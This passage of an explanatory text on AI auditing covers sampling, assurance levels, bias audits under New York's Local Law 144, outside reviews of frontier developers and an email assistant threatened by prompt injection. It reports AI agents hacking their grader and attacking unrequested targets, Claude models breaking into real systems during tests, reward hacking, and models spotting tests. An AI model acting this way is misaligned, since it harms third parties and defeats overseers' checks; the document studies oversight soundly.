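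The auditor has established that the confirmation window appears on the other 57 accounts. But an employee who clicks "confirm" without reading still meets the criterion, so the audit has not tested the threat modeller's guess of 90%.

### Which deviations matter

Auditors of any large organisation usually find some deviations, so they must judge which are important. Accountants call a deviation material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. Auditors who certify management systems distinguish major nonconformities, which cast doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results, from minor ones.

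This judgement depends on the number of deviations, what each one exposes and what caused it. If two of the three accounts belong to trainees who can't open confidential files and the third belongs to the payroll manager, the third matters most. If an administrator missed the three accounts during an update, the mistake is easy to correct. But if employees have found a way to turn the step off themselves, the safeguard is optional for everyone, and the auditor should treat even one case as serious.

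### Reasonable and limited assurance

How firmly an auditor can word a conclusion depends on the work done to support it. IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements* explains that ISAE 3000 covers subjects as different as sustainability reports and the effectiveness of a company's internal safeguards, and offers two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion. For the email assistant, the opinion could be that every account required confirmation on 30 June. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong and reports only having found nothing to suggest that the requirement was not met.

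The practical difference can be large. Suppose that 5% of accounts have confirmation off. An auditor who opens five accounts has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of seeing no exception, and could truthfully report that nothing had come to light. An auditor who opens 60 has only about a 5% chance of missing the problem. A reader who doesn't know the two forms of wording could easily find the reports equally reassuring.

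The auditor found three exceptions, so they can't give the email assistant a clean conclusion at either level. If the problem is material but confined to some accounts, the auditor can give a qualified conclusion, which means "yes, except for the following". If the problem is too widespread to treat as an exception, the conclusion is adverse.

### The report and the follow-up

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports on AI companies to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. The company could correct factual errors before publication but could not influence the conclusions. The board would receive the full report, and outsiders could receive a version without the sensitive details.

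The company then has to act on the findings, and the auditor may return to check. For the email assistant, the sample suggests that confirmation is off for about one account in 20, so the company has to search all accounts and remove the cause, rather than just turn confirmation back on for the three accounts the auditor found. At the follow-up, the auditor should take a new sample, because the original 60 accounts are now the most likely to have been fixed.

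### What three engagements certify

The same steps can support very different statements. The table compares a certificate for an AI management system, the bias audit that New York City requires for some hiring tools, and an outside review of a frontier developer's claims about risk. (Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models.)

| Engagement | Criteria | What a good result means | What can still be wrong |
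|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Requirements for how an organisation manages its AI | The organisation has a working process for finding and handling risks | A particular product may be unsafe |
| Bias audit under Local Law 144 | Set statistics for groups by sex, race and ethnicity | An independent auditor has calculated the statistics | The tool may discriminate, even according to those statistics |
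| Review of a frontier developer's risk claims | The claims and the developer's own safety framework | The evidence supports the claims | The developer may have made no claim about an important risk |

ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. To meet it, an organisation needs an AI policy, people with defined responsibilities, a procedure for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a way of correcting what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 safeguards, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. The certification auditor checks that these measures exist and that people use them.

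The email assistant's owner could hold such a certificate even if the model obeyed 2% of hostile emails, as long as the company had assessed and accepted that risk. The auditor would object if nobody had assessed it. The three accounts might also count against the company, since they suggest that it does not check its own safeguards. The certificate can therefore help a customer judge whether a supplier will notice and fix problems in future products, but it is a poor guide to whether the current product is safe.

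The bias audit is much more specific about the product. For a tool that scores applicants, for example, the auditor must base the impact ratios on the share of each group that scored above the median. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

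The choice of data can undermine the result even when the auditor follows the rules. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the published audit reports used data from real hiring and 16% used test data, which the law allows if there is too little real data. Some auditors produced the test data with a random-number generator, so the ratios they calculated reflect the generator's output rather than real hiring. Employers may also pool their data with those of other users of the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data.

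Missing data are a more common problem. In the earlier example, a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 40/120 and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio would rise to 1.

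Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated the same kind of range for the published ratios and found that 70% of them could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which is unlikely because it requires all the applicants with missing data to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot for audits that report only these ratios.

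### How outsiders review a frontier developer's claims

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the Forum's members, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It gives outside assessments three functions:

- **Confirmation** means checking whether the developer carried out its own assessment properly and whether the evidence supports its conclusions.
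- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claims by methods the outsiders choose, including attacks on the safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in a classified field.

Confirmation is the function closest to a conformance audit. Robustness testing largely overlaps with red teaming, and an outsider who supplements the developer's team helps produce the evidence that an auditor would later examine.

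Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. One way to check this is replication, which means running the developer's tests again. Assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Replication can expose scoring errors, or show that a small change in a question's wording changes the result. It can also be expensive, and the developer may be unable to share everything the assessors need. Because a model's answers vary, even an exact repetition may not give identical numbers.

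Replicating a badly designed test reproduces its flaws. In a methodology review, reviewers read the test's design and scoring rules to judge whether it measures the right thing. For example, a model that correctly answers questions about pathogens may know general microbiology but be unable to help with the practical steps that stop most would-be attackers. Reviewers can recommend changes, but they will miss errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

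In a holistic review, assessors follow the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release the model, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. For example, they might accept that the model failed every test but object that the testers were beginners when the claim also covers experts.

These reviews can go deeper than a bias audit, but their meaning is less settled. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare. The Forum represents the companies under review, and it says that developers decide when to bring in assessors and how far their work should go. An announcement that outsiders have "assessed" a model could mean that they reran one test or that they examined the whole case for releasing it.

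### Risks that the criteria leave out

An auditor looks for departures from the criteria, and so can miss a risk that the criteria omit. Suppose the email assistant's owner corrects every account and passes a second audit. The assistant could still leak a file through an automatically loaded image, because the criterion covers only mail. It could also tell an employee that a fraudster's bank details are genuine, since that answer never leaves the company.

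Local Law 144 has similar omissions, including age, disability and pregnancy. *Null Compliance* cites what it describes as the first case of algorithmic bias in hiring, which an employer settled with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2023. The software in that case automatically rejected older applicants. An auditor who calculated every ratio the New York law requires would have had no reason to check applicants' ages.

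Broader criteria are one possible remedy. If the criterion were that the assistant must not leak confidential information by any route, the auditor could examine the images as well. But the auditor would then have to decide which routes to test and how hard to try, and a second auditor might decide differently. Brundage and colleagues lean towards giving auditors this freedom. They want auditors to set their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge, because an auditor who only checks the methods a company has chosen will miss the same problems the company does. But this makes companies' results harder to compare.

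The company can also use its threat model and red-team findings to improve narrow criteria. After the OpenClaw case, for instance, it could add a requirement that the assistant's window never loads images from outside addresses. An auditor can check this in minutes, but criteria added this way help only with risks that somebody has already found.

### New York's law in practice

The effect of a law that requires audits also depends on who must have one, and New York largely let employers decide whether they did. *Null Compliance* examined what happened in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up largely of firms that had hired the university's graduates. The students searched as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on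 two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and the required notices telling applicants about the tool from 13. Eleven employers had posted both.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". In an ordinary audit, the company cannot remove itself from the scope so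 easily.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a motive to withhold a poor result, because a year of non-compliance could cost up to $547,500 in fines, while a low ratio might help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Selective publication would explain the good results, although the researchers could not prove it. Gerchick and colleagues' figure of 53% is much higher partly because it is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, and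 each audit contains many ratios.

The city did little to close these gaps. The State Comptroller's audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, directly tested the enforcing agency's work. According to DLA Piper, the agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Applicants who wanted to complain also had difficulty, because the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

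The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, and it now has more capacity to carry them out. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has gained money, staff and a research division under a new commissioner, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement could deal with missing and faulty audits, but the city would have to change the law to add a pass mark or cover age.

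### The case for audits

New York's experience is a good reason not to treat the existence of an audit as proof that a tool is fair, but a weaker reason to reject auditing, since the clearest evidence of the law's failures came from another audit. The Comptroller's staff had criteria for the agency's work and the authority to examine its files, and they could show that it had missed problems in documents it had already reviewed. The agency then had to respond publicly and commit to changes.

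Fixed criteria also make results comparable. Under the law's definition, the highest impact ratio in any group of results is 1. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the highest rate. Readers can spot this inconsistency because the law prescribes a formula. Nobody could have combined 116 audits in one dataset and found the errors if each auditor had written a general opinion on the tool's fairness.

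An audit is also useful to people who have no access to the system. Suppose a client sends confidential salary data to the company that owns the email assistant. The client can't inspect the company's accounts, and the company has good reasons not to let every client do so. But the client can read that an auditor opened 60 accounts and found three without confirmation, ask a competing supplier for a report on the same criterion, and make the next contract conditional on a follow-up audit that finds no such accounts.

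## How far an audit's conclusion can be trusted

If an auditor reports that three of the 60 email assistant accounts it checked lacked confirmation, a client still has to take a lot on trust. The company might have left some accounts off the list, or turned confirmation on for most accounts just before the audit. The auditor might have softened the report to keep the company's business. Audits of frontier developers raise the same doubts, but the stakes are higher and outsiders can check fewer of the facts.

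### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. At each higher level, the auditors stay longer, see more and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors see | What they do | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Run their own tests, do some red teaming, interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
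| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the systems' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents | Repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments, check that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including model weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Monitor models and computing power continuously, review major decisions as managers make them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
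| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus records that nobody can alter unnoticed | Test hardware for tampering, inspect sites unannounced, reward whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. AAL-1 auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but they assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They can catch mistakes, sloppiness and cherry-picked test results, but probably not fraud. AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is for cases where auditors have to expect determined cheating. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to verifying arms-control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement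 on AI.

Suppose the company that owns the email assistant is hiding a second version, used only by the sales department, that never asks for confirmation. AAL-1 auditors would test the version they were shown and miss the other one. AAL-2 auditors might hear about it from a salesperson, if they interviewed one. AAL-3 auditors would have the records of all outgoing mail and could see messages with no recorded confirmation. If the company had doctored those records, only AAL-4 auditors would be likely to notice.

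An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

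### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

Even an honest company and a competent auditor can produce a misleading report. The auditor may examine one part of the company correctly but treat it as if it represented the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe four ways this can happen.

"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the best-known or best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that this problem arose long before release, so an auditor who tested only the finished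 model could not have caught it.

"Configuration drift" means that the settings around the model differ from those the auditor examined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the real internet. An auditor who had read only the test instructions would have described them correctly but missed the connection.

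The third error is assuming that safe components make a safe system. An auditor who tested the email assistant's confirmation step and chat window separately could correctly pass both and still miss the leak through automatically loaded images.

The fourth, "boundary mismatch", can arise when a developer guards its public product well but leaves the model's weights poorly protected. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and usage limits that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies.

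Because of these errors, they want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. That is much harder than testing a product, and an AAL-1 audit can rule out only some of the four errors. If auditors have time for only one system, they can at least list the systems they left out.

### How access changes what auditors find

In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran a blind experiment to test how access to a model affects what auditors find. They trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the program that graded its answers, even by exploiting that program's mistakes. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed. The Foundation for American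 Innovation, a US think tank, observes that most outside auditors have the same limited access as the fourth team.

Only one team was in that position, so its failure could partly reflect skill or luck. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. The closest successor is AuditBench, the 2026 study in which an AI investigator searched for hidden behaviours. The investigator still failed in many runs, but the tool that helped it most doesn't require access to a model's weights or training data, so better questions can evidently make up for some missing access.

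Giving outsiders access to a company's records can also change the findings, because the company has to gather the records first. When Anthropic first looked for break-ins by its models, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic realised that its search had missed a set of tests with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic might not have found without METR's involvement. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

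### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In the autumn of 2026, METR twice reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), with very different access each time. The report, published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. One part concerns the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend, causes a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

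The case for that rating has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which roughly means the ability to do serious harm without being noticed. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases considered. Some of the claims are heavily hedged. For example, Anthropic calls it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had undetected pervasive misalignment.

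METR's reviewers based their review only on the internal version of the risk report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. Their conclusion therefore depends mostly on a claim about limited capabilities, and such claims get weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's own list of limitations says that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

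The reviewers also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This objection is serious for the same reason that a red team's failure to break a system means little if the team also fails against unsafe systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is higher. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Someone who began with a 50% probability that the risk was higher should still put it at about 42% after reading the report.

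METR's reviewers thought the conclusion was probably right but that the report hadn't done enough to establish it. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which gave them a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence would have.

The second review covered a different part of the report, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research, and METR had the private report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The two reviews aren't a controlled comparison, because they differ in subject as well as access. Still, in both cases METR endorsed Anthropic's overall rating and disputed part of the assessment behind it,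 and anyone who read only the headline conclusion would have missed the disagreement.

### Which levels auditors have reached

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of Brundage's many co-authors work for METR. The group expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if companies and funders invested heavily.

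Auditors have made uneven progress since then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That scope is broader than AAL-1 requires, but the assessment window was only a month. The October review of Anthropic's risk report was narrower, because METR's reviewers worked from a document, whereas AAL-1 auditors normally test the system themselves.

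The work that comes closest to AAL-2 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR published it on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. METR therefore had the access AAL-2 requires before it had done the months of work that level also calls for.

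A single scale assumes that time, access and independence rise together, so it works badly for audits where they don't. A company can't reach AAL-3 just by opening its files to auditors, because that level also requires that someone else pay for the audit and that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports.

### Who pays the auditor

In a September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, as a precedent, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

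Six days after the essay appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be one of these evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. The announcement acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and says that pooled or government funding would be better.

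More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published that day. It says that an evaluator should have no owner or governor from a frontier AI company, no other significant business with the company it evaluates, and no payment that depends on its findings. These conditions allow an ordinary fee. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and if much of that work involves Anthropic's models, the second condition would be hard to meet.

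Fees are not the only way to influence an evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share funders and staff with the AI industry. The head of one used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the Forum's detailed rules overlook pending job offers and let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has a job offer from the company under review at four times their current salary, and who also worries about not being invited back.

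Ties like these give evaluators reasons to be lenient, but they don't prove that any particular finding was wrong. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report while depending on Anthropic for access. One critical review doesn't rule out leniency, though, because outsiders can't tell how much harsher it might have been without that dependence.

### Who may redact the report

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that, under Amodei's terms for publication, Anthropic would keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a company that starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law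 at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, whatever the stated rule.

METR's two autumn reviews give some early evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. METR saw far more for the November assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

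This supports Amodei on one point, since METR was able to publish that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and Edwards on another. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other AI developers. That is a commercial motive as well as a safety one, and an outsider cannot separate the two. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts might have read it differently, but they cannot examine it.

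Deeper access can therefore make an auditor's conclusion better informed but harder for others to check. Readers of the public risk report could follow most of the reasoning in the October review, while for the November one they depend much more on METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important.

### Whether embedded evaluators are captured

Chiodo also worries that evaluators who get a badge, a desk and Friday drinks will befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, because someone handed a million documents can get no more done than someone handed none. Auditors could interview employees without sharing an office, but they would hear less of what people say outside interviews.

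METR had ties to AI companies before its team moved into Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The embedded team has six members, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Under Chiodo's rule that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, six people could cover only a small part of a frontier company's work.

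In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) likewise questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

Defenders of embedding reply that testing from outside is worse. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that many risks depend on procedures an outsider never sees, such as how staff respond to a warning. Outside testing is even less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. These arguments are strong, but Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo concedes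 that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Some proposals deal with capture directly. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several organisations at once and let them publish their disagreements, so that one team's friendships matter less. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, so that developers can't choose a lenient evaluator.

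Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer with voluntary measures, because a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of US law. Such a law could take away the company's choice over whether evaluators stay, if it also settled who appoints them and what they may publish.

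The email assistant's clients face the same problem on a smaller scale. Twenty of them could choose the auditor and split the fee, so the company would no longer control the auditor's payment. Their contracts would still need a clause requiring the company to give the auditor access.

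## When each method is used, from design to retirement

Each method needs different material to work on, so the stage a system has reached limits the choice of method. For example, a clause giving auditors access is of little use before there are records and settings to examine.

| Stage | What exists to examine | Methods it permits | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A diagram and a list of intended tools | Threat modelling | Almost everything, including whether to build the system |
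| Data and training | Data, training tasks, early versions of the model | Threat modelling, red teaming of early versions, audits of data records | The model itself |
| Internal use | A working system with a few users | All three, though the records are short | Tools, permissions, safeguards |
| Release | The finished system and its test results | Red teaming, audit against the release criteria | Safeguards and the release date |
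| Operation | Logs, real settings, real attacks | Audit, red teaming of a copy | Settings, filters, staff training |
| Major change | Old results and a new design | Threat modelling of the change, then red teaming | Whether to make the change |
| Incident | Records of what happened, and the people involved | Audit of the records, red teaming to reproduce the failure | Safeguards and the threat model |
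| Retirement | Accounts, access keys, stored data | Audit | What outlives the system |

### From the first diagram to the last access key

Tests, like designs, are easier to change early. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside reviews of a test's method most valuable early, while the developer can still redesign the test.

The email assistant's owner buys the model from a supplier, so it has no say in the training and must rely on what the supplier discloses. The supplier can still change a great deal during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, researchers training Claude Mythos Preview saw signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. They went back to a version from three days earlier that had not yet learned this. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about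 a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use as faulty, and required staff to recertify each repaired task before it could be used again. The procedure resembles an internal audit and shared its weaknesses. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer.

Mistakes at this stage can be hard to see. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of them with extra tasks that taught the model to accept legitimate obstacles. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees also found this second version more pleasant to use. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

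Testers first see real permissions when a system is used internally. The email assistant's owner could start with 20 employees in the IT department, and a red team could attack a copy with the same settings as theirs. An auditor could check those 20 accounts, but would have only a few weeks of logs.

As release approaches, there is more to examine and less time to do it. Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for leading AI developers, usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on a model, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. An audit at even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels takes weeks. To finish before release, an auditor therefore has to begin with things that don't depend on the final model, such as who can delay a release and how the company monitors its systems.

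Retirement is easy to neglect because the system no longer does anything. When the company switches the assistant off, the account it used to read everyone's mail may still work, and its logs and memory still contain that mail. An attacker who finds the old access key could then read the mail without prompt injection. The auditor's criteria could require the company to revoke every key and either delete each copy of the data or record why it is keeping it. The company should keep some logs in case a client discovers a leak a year later. It also has to know where the copies are, which is easiest to record at the design stage.

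### What makes a result expire

Every result in the earlier sections is specific to one version of the email assistant, and some are also specific to a particular set of attackers or day, so different events make different results out of date.

Suppose the company lets the assistant read and edit calendars. The diagram gains one data store and three data flows, because outsiders' invitations arrive in the calendar, and the assistant reads it and writes to it. Under the STRIDE matching rules, that adds 3 + (3 × 3) = 12 combinations to the original 49. A stranger can also now hide an instruction in an invitation, and the red team's 300 clean attempts are no evidence about this because they all arrived by email. The auditor's criterion covers only mail, but an invitation sent by the assistant can also carry information out of the company. When the assistant gains a new tool, the company should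 therefore update the threat model first, then red team the new threats it lists and revise the audit criteria.

A changed filter leaves the diagram as it was, so the company can go straight to a retest by the red team.

Most of the threat list also still applies to a new model version, but the rates measured on the old one do not. After the 2026 incidents described below, Anthropic built a simulated security exercise that tempts a model to attack outsiders, and counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful. This happened in 22% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8, 82% for Mythos 5 and 31% for Opus 5. Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates literally, because its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But a customer who had tested Opus 4.8 and then switched to Mythos 5 would have been relying on a rate less than half that of the new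 model. Because a newer model can be worse, as it was here, the customer needs to retest when the version changes. If the supplier can replace the model without saying so, the customer also needs a contract that requires notice.

New attacks are easy to miss because nothing inside the company changes when they appear. Somebody has to follow the news to notice that an earlier test that found no problems doesn't cover them. A red team should try each important new attack and, if it works, the threat modeller should look for other places where it might work too.

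An incident at another company can be just as good a reason to look again. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a search. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later, and by 24 July it had found three break-ins by Claude models, the earliest from April. Anthropic had not noticed them, and neither had the contractor that ran the tests or the two victims that Anthropic initially reached.

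A routine settings change can make audit findings out of date. If an administrator turns off confirmation for a colleague on 1 July, a report on the settings at 30 June is still correct for that date but is now misleading. Audits should therefore be repeated on a schedule, or an automatic check should compare every account's settings with the criterion each night.

No company can repeat every assessment after every small update. The email assistant's owner could have a program replay all the saved attacks whenever anything changes, and reserve expensive experts for new tools and new models, about which old attacks reveal little.

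### What the rules require

Legislators and standards bodies have written some of this timing into rules. They differ in which of the three methods they demand.

| Rule | Applies from | Threat modelling | Red teaming | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Required in substance, as risk analysis | Testing required, red teaming not specified | Only for some biometric systems and some products |
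| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Required in substance, as risk assessment | Required | Not required, though the code of practice calls for outside evaluators |
| ETSI baseline (EN 304 223) | Voluntary | Required to meet the standard | Security testing required | Independent testers recommended |
| California's frontier law | 1 January 2026 | Developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk | Voluntary | Voluntary, but developers must disclose the role of outsiders |
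| New York's frontier law | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The AI Act's high-risk systems are either put to sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, or part of products that already have their own safety laws. The email assistant fits neither description, but it would probably fit the first if the company began using it to screen job applications. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, testing and record-keeping.

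These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. The Council of the European Union (2026) explains in the amendment's preamble that the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that are supposed to apply them.

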